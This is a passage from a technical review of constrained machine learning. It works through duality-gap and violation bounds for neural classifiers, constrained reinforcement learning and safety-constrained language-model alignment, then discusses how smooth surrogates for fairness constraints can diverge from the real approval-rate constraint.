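As before, M is the most a loss can change per unit of change in the output, and m is the number of constraints. The constant β limits how fast the slopes of the losses can change, μ measures the curvature of the main loss, and σ measures how independent the constraints are. Δ is the larger of the multiplier sums for the ideal problem and the network's problem. Because φ* satisfies every constraint, f can't violate any of them by more than C√ν.

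The duality gap bound in the previous section is proportional to ν, but this one is proportional to its square root. Making ν 100 times smaller therefore makes the bound on the gap 100 times smaller but the bound on the violation only ten times smaller. If there is one constraint and all the constants and multipliers equal 1, C is 6:

| ν | Bound on the duality gap | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|
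| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.006 |

If stricter constraints raised the multipliers from 1 to 10, C would be about 56, and the violation bound in the middle row would be 0.56.

The square root appears because a smooth curve is flat near its peak. A parabola with curvature 1 falls only 0.0001 at a distance of 0.014 from its peak. Replacing the ideal class with the network class changes the dual function by at most Mν(1 + Σλᵢ) at any given λ, which can move its peak by a distance proportional to √ν. The ideal model's violations then change in proportion to that shift. Replacing the ideal function with a network at the same multipliers adds another term in √ν. The actual violation can be much smaller than the bound, as in the t² example of the previous section, where it shrank in proportion to ν rather than √ν.

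One of the theorem's assumptions is that the main loss is *strongly convex* in the model's output, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. This rules out ties like the one between A and B, because a rich class would contain a close match for the average of the two models, and the curvature would give that average a clearly lower Lagrangian than either. Squared error is strongly convex. The assistant's average reward is linear, so it has no curvature, although the term that keeps the assistant close to its starting model would supply some.

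The theorem requires the constraints to be convex and smooth, which excludes counts of violations. They must also be independent at the ideal solution, so that no constraint's slope there is a combination of the others'. Elenter and colleagues admit that this condition is not easy to satisfy. The equal-recall requirement fails this condition because Chen and colleagues write the requirement as two opposite inequalities, which makes σ zero and the bound infinite. Limits for heavily overlapping subgroups could make σ very small. The theorem also requires a function that satisfies all the constraints by a wider margin than the models it covers.

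Finally, the theorem assumes that the Lagrangian is minimised exactly at the optimal multipliers. A second result by Elenter and colleagues allows a training error of ρ in each round. With the constants used in the table, ρ = 0.01 alone permits a violation of about 0.42, however large the network is. This result applies to the round with the highest dual value, which may not be the last, and it omits the error from estimating the losses on a finite sample.

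For constraints that must hold on almost every input, Boero and colleagues prove a guarantee for at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian and leave extending it to all minimisers for future work. Their bound on the loss includes the average of each example's multiplier times its remaining room below the limit. Developers can compute this average after training, and a large value suggests that the multipliers and the model do not match.

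### How well the COMPAS experiment tests the bound

Elenter and colleagues tested their theory on a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, trained for 400 iterations. They required the network's predictions to stay nearly the same when gender or race was changed in the input. The difference between the two predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, could average at most 0.001. For a prediction of 50%, a divergence of 0.001 means a change of about 2 percentage points. The final model had about the same accuracy and violations as a random mixture of the models saved during training. As the researchers made the model class richer, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten.

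The experiment varied the richness of the model class without changing the network's width. A fixed random linear map compressed the data to fewer dimensions before they entered the network. Formally, this restricts the model class, because a network applied to compressed data is a network on the original data with restricted first-layer weights. But compression also discards information, so two defendants with different records can become identical, and adding neurons would not separate them. The experiment supports the claim that a less restricted class has smaller violations, but it does not show what happens when developers widen a network and leave the data unchanged.

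The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that width isn't decisive. Their network had about three times as many hidden neurons as that of Elenter and colleagues and used the same dataset, yet its last model was much worse than the mixture. The difference probably comes from the constraints. Elenter and colleagues used a smooth divergence that is convex in the predictions, whereas Chen and colleagues constrained recall, which is a count, with two opposite inequalities that can't both hold strictly. The experiments also used different training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

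### Methods that settle on one model

Dual ascent can swing between policies even when the model class is fully expressive. Suppose an agent can take a risky shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or wait, with a reward and a cost of 0. If the average cost must not exceed 0.5, the best policy is to choose each action with probability 0.5. A table of probabilities can represent that policy exactly, so ν is zero, and the duality gap is zero too. But always taking the shortcut maximizes the Lagrangian for any λ below 1, and always waiting maximizes it for any λ above 1. Because the objective has no curvature, and a richer model class cannot add any, dual ascent jumps between a policy that violates the constraint and one that earns no reward.

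Problems of this kind, extended over many steps and situations, are called constrained Markov decision processes. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves guarantees for the final policy when policies are stored as tables and when linear functions can approximate the problem. With tables, the effort one of its methods needs to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much effort. These guarantees come from the design of the algorithm and don't cover neural networks.

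For neural networks, researchers have tried changing the Lagrangian itself. The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a squared penalty. In the form given by *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) for a constraint that must hold with equality, it is

$$L_\alpha(\theta,\lambda)=\ell_0(f_\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_1(f_\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\ell_1(f_\theta)^2.$$

On the chart of loss against violation, this replaces the straight line with a downward-opening parabola, which can reach into a dent. In the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, no fixed weight gave the right answer of π/6. With α = 6 and λ ≈ 0.58, the function becomes cos x + 0.58(sin x − 0.5) + 3(sin x − 0.5)², and its minimum between 0 and π/2 is at π/6.

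*AL-CoLe* (2025) applies the augmented Lagrangian to constrained learning and concludes that such problems are learnable without the error of order Mν that earlier theory had left. Learnable still means coming within a chosen tolerance, however small but above zero, with high probability and given enough data.

Other work reduces the swings by changing how the multiplier updates. In ordinary dual ascent, the multiplier reflects accumulated violations, so it stays high after the model has become safe and pushes the model further than necessary. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, make the multiplier respond to the current violation as well. This reliably steadied the multipliers in their experiments, but standard momentum methods did not. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian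 Method in Disguise* (2025) later proved that a method of this type is equivalent to alternating gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian, which helps explain how the method can settle on models that no fixed weight would select.

### What a safety margin adds

When ν is positive, a bound of C√ν still allows some violation, so it does not show that a network is feasible. Developers can achieve exact feasibility by training against a stricter limit. If they require ℓᵢ ≤ −δ and the model violates that limit by at most δ, it satisfies the original constraint. A richer class allows a smaller margin δ, because a ν that is 100 times smaller reduces the required margin by a factor of about ten.

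This margin has to be larger than the one in the proof of the duality gap bound. A margin of Mν was enough there because the proof uses the network closest to the ideal function. In practice the margin has to cover whichever minimiser training returns, so it must be at least C√ν. Tightening the limit also tends to raise the multipliers, which increases C and the loss in performance. With the constants from the table and ν = 0.0001, the margin would have to be at least 0.06. A margin that large is impossible in the COMPAS experiment, because the limit is only 0.001 and a divergence can't be negative. Even if C stayed at 6, ν would have to be below about 0.00000003 for the margin to fit within that limit.

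A margin smaller than the swings makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them. In the example with models A and B, tightening the limit by 0.1 changes their violations to +0.3 and −0.1. The multiplier then rises three times as fast under A as it falls under B, so A appears in one round out of four instead of one in two. Eliminating A takes a margin of 0.2, the full size of the swing.

Since nobody can compute C or ν for a real network, developers have to choose the margin by trial and check the trained model on held-out data. They can also search the saved models for one that passes. In the COMPAS run with the 85% violation rate, the other 15% of the iterations shown satisfied every constraint. But the more models developers test on the same data, the more likely one is to pass by luck, so the final check needs fresh data or a stricter confidence bound.

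## Constraints on agents and language models

Unlike a classifier's labels for photos, an agent's actions affect what the agent faces next, so a constraint on an agent usually covers a whole run. For example, a delivery robot might have to spend less than 5% of its time on busy roads. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. The robot's state might be its position and battery level.

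Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write the constrained decision problem as

$$P^\star=\max_{\pi}\ V_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi)\ge c_i,\qquad V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At each step, r₀ is the reward for the main task, and every other rᵢ measures a requirement whose total must reach cᵢ. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter. A limit on harm fits this form if harm counts as negative reward. Because the agent maximises reward, D* is now an upper bound on P*, and the duality gap is D* − P*.

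### Why there is no gap over all policies

The total reward is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose an agent can enter a second room or leave, and once inside it can take a prize worth 1 or leave. Policy A always enters and takes the prize. Policy B always leaves, whichever room it is in. If we average their action probabilities, the agent enters half the time and, once inside, takes the prize half the time. It earns 0.25 on average, which is less than 0.5, the average of the rewards for A and B. A policy that enters half the time and always takes the prize once inside does earn 0.5.

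In their proof, Paternain and colleagues construct such policies by averaging how often the agent takes each action in each state. The *occupation measure* ρ(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. If the agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows A or B for the whole run, its frequencies are midway between those of A and B. A single policy can match these frequencies without remembering the coin toss by choosing each action in state s in proportion to the averaged ρ(s, a). In the example, only A visits the second room, so the matching policy always takes the prize there. The set of achievable frequencies is therefore convex.

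The total reward is also linear in these frequencies, because (1 − γ)Vᵢ is the sum of rᵢ(s, a) weighted by ρ(s, a). The achievable points on the chart of reward against requirement therefore form a convex region, so D* = P*. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and at least one policy that exceeds every requirement. It applies to counts, such as a reward of −1 for each step on a busy road, because the average of a count is linear in the frequencies.

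### How small errors grow over time

A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a class ε-universal if, for every possible policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by a total of at most ε in every state. The constant ε has the same role here as ν did for classifiers. They prove that errors stay bounded even though an early mistake can lead the agent into states that the ideal policy would never reach. The occupation measures of the ideal policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

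That difference can still be large. Suppose a robot follows a path beside a ditch it cannot get out of. The ideal policy never steers into the ditch, but the network does so with probability 0.005 at each step. The action probabilities differ by 0.005 for each of two actions, so ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the robot spends about a third of its discounted time in the ditch. The occupation measures differ by 0.67, and the bound is 1. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because two occupation measures can never differ by more than 2.

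Reward adds up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the error in Vᵢ can reach ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward. Paternain and colleagues conclude that using a network adds almost no error, because a large enough one makes ε as small as desired. This is right for a fixed horizon, but an agent that runs ten times as long needs an ε ten times smaller just to keep its frequencies equally accurate. Long tasks therefore need more expressive policies than short ones.

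### A patrol that no fixed weighting produces

The risky shortcut in the previous section showed that a zero duality gap does not ensure that the Lagrangian leads to a feasible policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller example, in which an agent monitors two regions from a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and, subject to that, as much time as possible at the base. Rewards are undiscounted long-run averages per step. Tossing a fair coin in every state solves the problem, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place, so P* is 1/3.

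The Lagrangian turns the requirements into rewards. Apart from a constant, each step at the base gives a reward of 1, and each step in a region gives a reward equal to that region's multiplier. The table gives the best behaviour when both multipliers equal λ.

| λ | Best behaviour | Time at base | Time in the regions | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Return to base every second step | 1/2 | 1/2 between them | 0.417 |
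| 1 | Any policy | Any achievable share | Any achievable share | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | Settle in one region | 0 | All in one region | 0.500 |

For any λ below 1, the two regions share only half of the agent's time, so at least one of them gets less than a third. Above 1, trips to the base lower the reward, so the agent does best by staying in one region. If it picks the region by a coin toss at the start, each region gets half the time on average over many runs, but in every run one region gets none. At 1, every step earns the same reward, so the correct policy ties with all others, including one that never visits the second region. Unequal multipliers make the agent neglect the region with the lower multiplier.

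The lowest dual value is 1/3, the same as P*, so the duality gap is zero. The class already contains every policy, so a more expressive network could not help. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such problems to be widespread. An unconstrained decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often has only random solutions. In those cases, the best multipliers must tie a random policy that solves the problem with a deterministic one that does not.

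### Letting the policy see the multipliers

Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the learning algorithm draws random combinations of state and multipliers, and the policy learns the best action for each. The usual multiplier updates start only when the agent is in use. They run every few steps, so the multiplier of a neglected region grows until the policy switches to that region.

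With this procedure, the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its expected reward falls short of P* by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the multiplier update and B is the largest possible difference between a reward and its requirement in one step. In the patrol, B is 2/3, so the shortfall is at most about 0.11 for η = 0.5 and 0.002 for η = 0.01.

In a simulation with rounds of ten steps, the policy in one region flipped between always leaving and always staying. The agent spent exactly a third of its time in that region on average over all rounds, but not in any of the rounds plotted. The policy also switched under ordinary training, which adjusts the network and the multipliers together. However, it took about 8,000 rounds to react after a multiplier had passed 1, because the network had to relearn the other behaviour, and the temporary violations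 were larger. In another test of the remedy, on a map with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

Expressiveness matters for this remedy because a single network must represent the best behaviour for every combination of multipliers, and the guarantee assumes that it can. The remedy also suits a patrol better than a safety limit, because extra time in a region tomorrow can make up for time missed today, but later caution does not undo a harmful action.

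### The ideal distribution over responses

For a language model, the prompt can serve as the state and the whole response as a single action. Developers also usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty removes the ties that spoil the patrol. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, study the problem

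$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\ge b.$$

The reference model π_ref is the model before safety training. The safety score g is the cost with its sign reversed, and b is the improvement that developers require. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π can be any distribution over responses, the problem is convex and has no duality gap. For each multiplier there is exactly one best policy:

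$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its combined score r + λg. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses and the reference model gives each half the time. The risky one has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, and the safe one scores 0 on both. Developers want the risky response at most 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the model gives it 88% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 1.69. Its behaviour changes smoothly with λ, so finding the right multiplier also finds the right policy. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, the same change happens over a narrower range of λ. The risky response appears 99% of the time at λ = 0.95 and less than 1% of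 the time at λ = 1.05. If β were zero, the model would jump from one response to the other, as the patrol does.

Huang and colleagues use the formula to find λ before any safety training. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, and calculate how each λ would reweight them. They then train the model once with the best λ fixed, which is why the method is called "one-shot". They tested it on Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The required improvements ranged from −1.4 to 5.4 points. The trained models' safety scores were close to the predictions, and the constraints were "nearly satisfied".

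The one-shot λ is the best multiplier for the set of all distributions. The best multiplier for the network may differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore start from the one-shot value and then correct it. Their method, CAID, trains the model for one pass through the data, measures the safety of its own responses, updates λ and trains again. They prove that the duality gap of the network's problem satisfies

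$$0\le D^\star-P^\star\le\big(M+\beta+M\|\lambda_\nu\|_1\big)\,\nu.$$

M is the largest absolute value of the reward or of the constraint score, and ‖λ_ν‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly tightened problem. The bound is the same as the one for classifiers except for the added β, which appears because ν must now also cover the error in the divergence penalty. One step of the proof states that at least one policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers is feasible. The two-constraint example in the previous section contradicts this, but the bound does not depend on that step.

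As with classifiers, the error in the constraint shrinks only with the square root of ν. For the one-shot method, the average safety score of a network that maximises the Lagrangian exactly differs from the ideal one by at most

$$\sqrt{2L\,\big(M+\beta+M\|\lambda^\star\|_1\big)\,\nu},$$

where λ* is the best multiplier over all distributions. With a single constraint, L is the largest variance of the safety score divided by β. If M = 10, β = 0.1, λ* = 1, ν = 0.001 and the variance is 1, the bound on the duality gap is about 0.02, while the bound on the safety error is 0.63. For the iterative method, the corresponding bound is at least twice as large when the multipliers are the same. In the experiments the iterative method did better, so the bounds do not explain the results.

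### How closely the trained models met their constraints

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and responses that people rated separately for helpfulness and safety. Both methods started from Alpaca-7b-reproduced and used the same learned reward and safety models. For each multiplier update, the iterative method generated 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. The table gives the improvement in the average safety score on test prompts, with 95% confidence intervals, and the gain in the helpfulness score.

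| Required improvement | Iterative: safety | One-shot: safety | Iterative: helpfulness | One-shot: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | 8.63 | 6.93 |
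| 8 | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The iterative method's average met six of the seven requirements, and the one-shot method's met two. If the whole confidence interval has to meet the requirement, the iterative method's count falls to three and the one-shot method's stays at two. The iterative results for 3 and 4 are identical in every digit, so they may describe the same model or contain a copying error.

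Both methods trained the same network with the same kind of adjustable weights, so expressiveness was equal. At some thresholds their safety scores still differed by more than three points, which must be due to the training procedure. The one-shot results are also much worse than those of Huang and colleagues, who used the same starting model and dataset and found that safety closely matched the predictions. Different training settings may explain this.

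In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied two constraints, harmlessness and humour, to a LLaMA2-7B model they had first fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They tried 14 pairs of required improvements and measured the average improvements on 2,000 test prompts. They describe the constraints as generally satisfied, but both averages met their limits in 7 of the 14 cases. The misses ranged from tiny, such as a humour gain of 0.596 where the limit was 0.6, to large. When both requirements were 0.2, harmlessness improved by 0.133 and humour by 0.039. The model met the strictest pair of requirements, with both at 1, but its helpfulness did not improve.

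### Is the parametrization gap small after fine-tuning?

All of these bounds depend on ν. Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable partly because overparameterized language models are universal approximators. As with classifiers, this does not show that a particular 7-billion-parameter model, like the one here, is large enough for ν to be small.

With the gap defined this way, ν cannot be small. The ideal class contains every possible policy, including those that assign one arbitrary response to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, specifying an arbitrary 500-token response takes about 7,500 bits. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters holds 112 billion bits, enough to specify responses to about 15 million prompts, and there are far more three-token prompts than that. Therefore, for some assignment of responses, no matter how the parameters are set, the model gives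 the assigned response a probability of at most one half on at least one prompt. On that prompt, the model's distribution differs from the ideal policy's by at least 1, so ν is at least 1. Safety scores in the experiment fall below −20, which makes the term Mν more than 20 points, while the required improvements are 3 to 9 points.

The proofs can manage with less. They only need the network to come close to the ideal policies π_λ for a few values of λ, and those are far more orderly than an arbitrary list of responses. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the ideal probability of the next token v after the text z is

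$$\pi_\lambda(v\,|\,x,z)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\,|\,x,z)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r+\lambda g}{\beta}\right)\Big|\ x,z,v\right],$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the response. Chittepu and colleagues call this next-token distribution intractable to compute. A trained network would have to approximate the average in a single step. Small errors also add up over a response, as they do for the robot beside the ditch. If the probabilities of each token are off by 0.001 in total, the distributions over responses of 500 tokens can differ by as much as 0.5.

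The value of β makes the task harder. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1, so each extra point of combined score multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The scores vary by tens of points, so the ideal policy concentrates on very high-scoring responses, even ones the reference model would rarely give.

The experiments also did not use the full expressiveness of the 7-billion-parameter models. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to some of the weight matrices. The rank, here 8, limits how complex the addition can be. If the adapters cover the usual two matrices in each of the 32 layers, training adjusts about 4.2 million parameters. So ν depends on the models that these adapters can reach, regardless of any universal approximation theorem for the whole network.

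Zhang and colleagues also expect ν to be small because developers keep aligned models close to the reference. An adapter set to zero reproduces the reference exactly, so ν is at most d, the distance from the reference to the ideal policy. But if the ideal policy improves average safety by 5 points, Md must be at least 5. Using d as the estimate of ν then gives an error term at least as large as the improvement, so this argument alone does not make the bound tight enough to distinguish the ideal policy from no safety training.

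The trained models may still be near the best feasible ones, but the duality theorems do not yet explain why the measured scores came close to their targets.

### Steadier training and no training

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce the swings of ordinary training by adding a prediction to each update. In their language-model experiment, the multiplier responds to the current violation plus its change since the previous update, so it rises less when the violation is already shrinking. The final policy converges to the exact solution if it can be any distribution over responses, but a network policy converges to a neighbourhood of the best policy in its class. The expression for the neighbourhood's size has terms for noise and numerical error in the updates, which larger batches reduce,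 but none for network size.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with two actions, one of which the policy may choose at most 30% of the time. With both step sizes at 0.6, the predictive updates converge and ordinary updates never do. The penalty β is positive in this example, and a calculation near the solution shows that ordinary updates would also converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24. Their test on Alpaca-7b-reproduced likewise used step sizes chosen to make ordinary training unstable. In that setting, their method met the safety constraint, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. This is good evidence that their method works even when step sizes are poorly chosen, but it doesn't show that well-tuned ordinary training fails.

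Chittepu and colleagues do not change the language model's weights. Their method, LARA, estimates λ from a small set of prompts, samples several responses from the frozen model and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the estimated λ was 0.6, and cost and helpfulness changed as the theory predicts at values above and below it. The method does not require a network to learn the ideal policy, but picking the best of a few samples only approximates that policy. It also cannot return a response that the frozen model never produces. In the same comparison, Safe RLHF, which does change the weights, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

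### The constraint is a learned score

All of these safety experiments measure harm with another trained model, and making the language model more expressive does not correct that model's errors. Huang and colleagues prove that if the safety model has an error of ε_g, the trained language model can miss the true constraint by an amount proportional to ε_g. But they define ε_g over responses from the reference model, while the constraint applies to the trained model. A mistake on a rare type of response may hardly affect ε_g, yet matter a great deal once training has made that type common.

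The choice of scorer can change the apparent result. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses that LARA selected from several samples, changing λ made little difference to helpfulness or harmlessness. They attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. A judge that mixes the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them, but part of the safety gain may also exist only in the specialised models' scores.

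### The missing comparison of sizes

None of the language-model papers discussed here trains models of several sizes under the same constraint and reports how closely each one meets it. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It trains models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to turn questions into database queries under the same five constraints, but does not report how often each size met them. One constraint required at least 95% of the queries to run without an error, and the others set 95% targets for the response's format and length. The larger model was more accurate, with 85.2% against 82.0% on one benchmark and 61.9% against 55.0% on a harder one. The paper also proves the same kind of duality bound as Zhang and colleagues.

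Chittepu and colleagues report that LARA's estimated multiplier met the cost limit for Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Because LARA only selects among finished responses, these results provide little evidence about whether a larger network can learn a constrained policy more exactly.

Researchers could use adapters to run the missing test with little compute. A rank-64 adapter can reach every model that a rank-8 adapter on the same matrices can, so ν cannot increase with rank. Researchers could keep the base model, data, scoring models and safety limit fixed, train at several ranks with several random seeds, and compare the violations. They would need to tune the training at each rank, because the results of Zhang and colleagues show that a change of procedure alone can move the safety score by three points.

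## When a smooth stand-in replaces the real constraint

Constraints on counts of decisions, such as refusals, errors or loan approvals, provide no useful gradient for training, so developers replace the count with a smooth surrogate.

### Surrogates for a difference in approval rates

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score t and approves everyone who scores above zero. The four applicants in group A score 1, 1, 1 and −1. The four in group B score 3, 1, −1 and −1. The model approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B, so the difference in approval rates, called the *risk difference*, is 0.25. A surrogate replaces the step from 0 (reject) to 1 (approve) with a function s(t) and compares the two groups' averages of s(t).

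| Function | s(t) | Average, A | Average, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real decision | 1 if t > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Linear | t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(t + 1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Sigmoid, scaled by 5 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ᵗ) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.245 |

If the lender allowed a difference of at most 0.1, this model would pass under the linear, hinge and unscaled sigmoid surrogates but violate the actual constraint.

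Another common choice, the *covariance* surrogate, measures how strongly the scores vary with group membership. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* that it is proportional to the linear surrogate.

### What expressiveness does for a surrogate objective

Developers also use surrogates for the main objective, because an error rate is a count too. There, a richer model class does help.

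Suppose a model class contains only the functions h(x) = wx. Nine inputs in ten have x = 1 and the label +1, and the tenth has x = 20 and the label −1. Any positive w misclassifies 10% of inputs, and any negative w misclassifies 90%. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)) for a label y, is a surrogate for the error rate, but its average is lowest at w = −0.05 because the input at 20 dominates. Minimizing it exactly therefore gives a model that misclassifies 90% of inputs. A class that could choose its output at each input separately would reach a hinge loss of zero and make no errors.

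The *minimizability gap* measures this limitation. Let C(h, x) be the expected loss of model h at input x. For a class 𝓗, the gap is

$$M(\mathcal H)=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E_x[C(h,x)]-\mathbb E_x\Big[\min_{h\in\mathcal H}C(h,x)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of the best single model. The second is the loss if we could pick a different model from the class for each input. In the example, the best single model has a hinge loss of 0.945. Choosing w = 1 for the inputs at 1 and w = −0.05 for the input at 20 brings the loss to zero, so the gap is 0.945.

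The gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions, which includes practically any function one could write down. Such a function can take any value at any input, so a single function can make the best choice at every input. In a restricted class, a choice that suits one input usually constrains the output at others, so the gap is generally positive. The gap does not always shrink as a class grows, since a class with only one model also has a gap of zero. But it can never exceed the approximation error, which is the difference between the best loss in the class and the best loss of any function, and this error cannot rise when a class expands.

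An *H-consistency bound* uses these gaps to relate the two losses. Write R₀₁ for the error rate, R_s for the surrogate loss, and a star for the lowest value in the class. In the form given by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, the bound is

$$R_{01}(h)-R_{01}^\star+M_{01}\le\Gamma\big(R_s(h)-R_s^\star+M_s\big).$$

The bound means that if a model's surrogate loss is close to the lowest in its class and the surrogate's gap is small, the model's error rate is also close to the lowest in its class. The function Γ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss in the example, Γ is the identity, so the upper bound on the perfectly trained model's error rate is 94.5%, and its actual rate is 90%. Mao and colleagues prove that for smooth losses Γ behaves like a square root near zero, so the bound on the excess error shrinks more slowly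 than the surrogate's excess loss.

Older results, known as Bayes consistency, apply to the class of all measurable functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, considers them irrelevant to training with any smaller class. Large networks come closest to the favourable case, in which some model in the class fits the data perfectly and the gaps vanish. Mao and colleagues regard this case as particularly relevant to complex neural networks.

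### Why constraints do not inherit this guarantee

The H-consistency bound is informative only when the surrogate is near its minimum, but a constraint requires only that the surrogate stay below a limit. Models with the same surrogate value can make very different decisions.

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) illustrates this with a linear surrogate. In one dataset, the surrogate risk difference is 0 and the real one is 0.25, as in the table above. In another, the surrogate difference is 0.5 and the real one is 0. A constraint on the surrogate would accept the unfair classifier in the first dataset and reject the fair one in the second. The second mismatch also occurs when group A's scores are 3, 1, −1 and −1 and group B's are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The model approves half of each group, but the average scores are 0.5 and 0.

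Greater expressiveness can make it easier to satisfy the surrogate constraint without satisfying the real one. Suppose a lender approves applicants with positive scores, and the surrogate requires equal average scores in place of equal approval rates. Group A scores 1, 1, 1 and −1, and group B scores 1, −1, −1 and −1, so the approval rates are 75% and 25%. A flexible network can raise only the approved group B applicant's score, from 1 to 5. Both groups then average 0.5, so the surrogate constraint holds exactly, although no decision has changed. If that applicant repaid the loan, the change would also lower the usual logarithmic loss. A linear model usually cannot change one score without changing many others, so it is more likely to have to change some decisions. Ordinary gradient steps could produce this outcome without any deliberate exploitation of the surrogate.

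A surrogate that never underestimates the violation would rule this out. The real difference equals the share of A approved, plus the share of B rejected, minus 1. Replacing both shares with hinge averages gives

$$\mathbb E_A[s(t)]+\mathbb E_B[s(-t)]-1,\qquad s(t)=\max(t+1,0),$$

which is never below the real difference. The trouble is that fairness needs a limit in both directions. If we add the expression above to the one with A and B swapped, we get the average of s(t) + s(−t) over group A, plus the same average over group B, minus 2. For the hinge, s(t) + s(−t) is always at least 2, so the sum is at least 2 and one of the two directions must be at least 1. A real risk difference can never exceed 1, so no useful limit can hold in both directions, whatever the model class. The same is true of every convex function that lies on or above the step.

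Zhang, Wu and Wu derive corrected limits on convex surrogates, which would guarantee that a classifier meeting them also meets the real limit. The correction uses the smallest risk difference that any classifier could produce on the data. For a real limit of 0.05 on Adult, a set of census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, their formula for the hinge gives a corrected limit of about 0.08. This is still far below 1, so no classifier can meet it in both directions. In their experiments, they varied the limits and reached smaller real differences than two earlier methods, but the guarantee cannot explain this result.

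### Points far from the decision boundary

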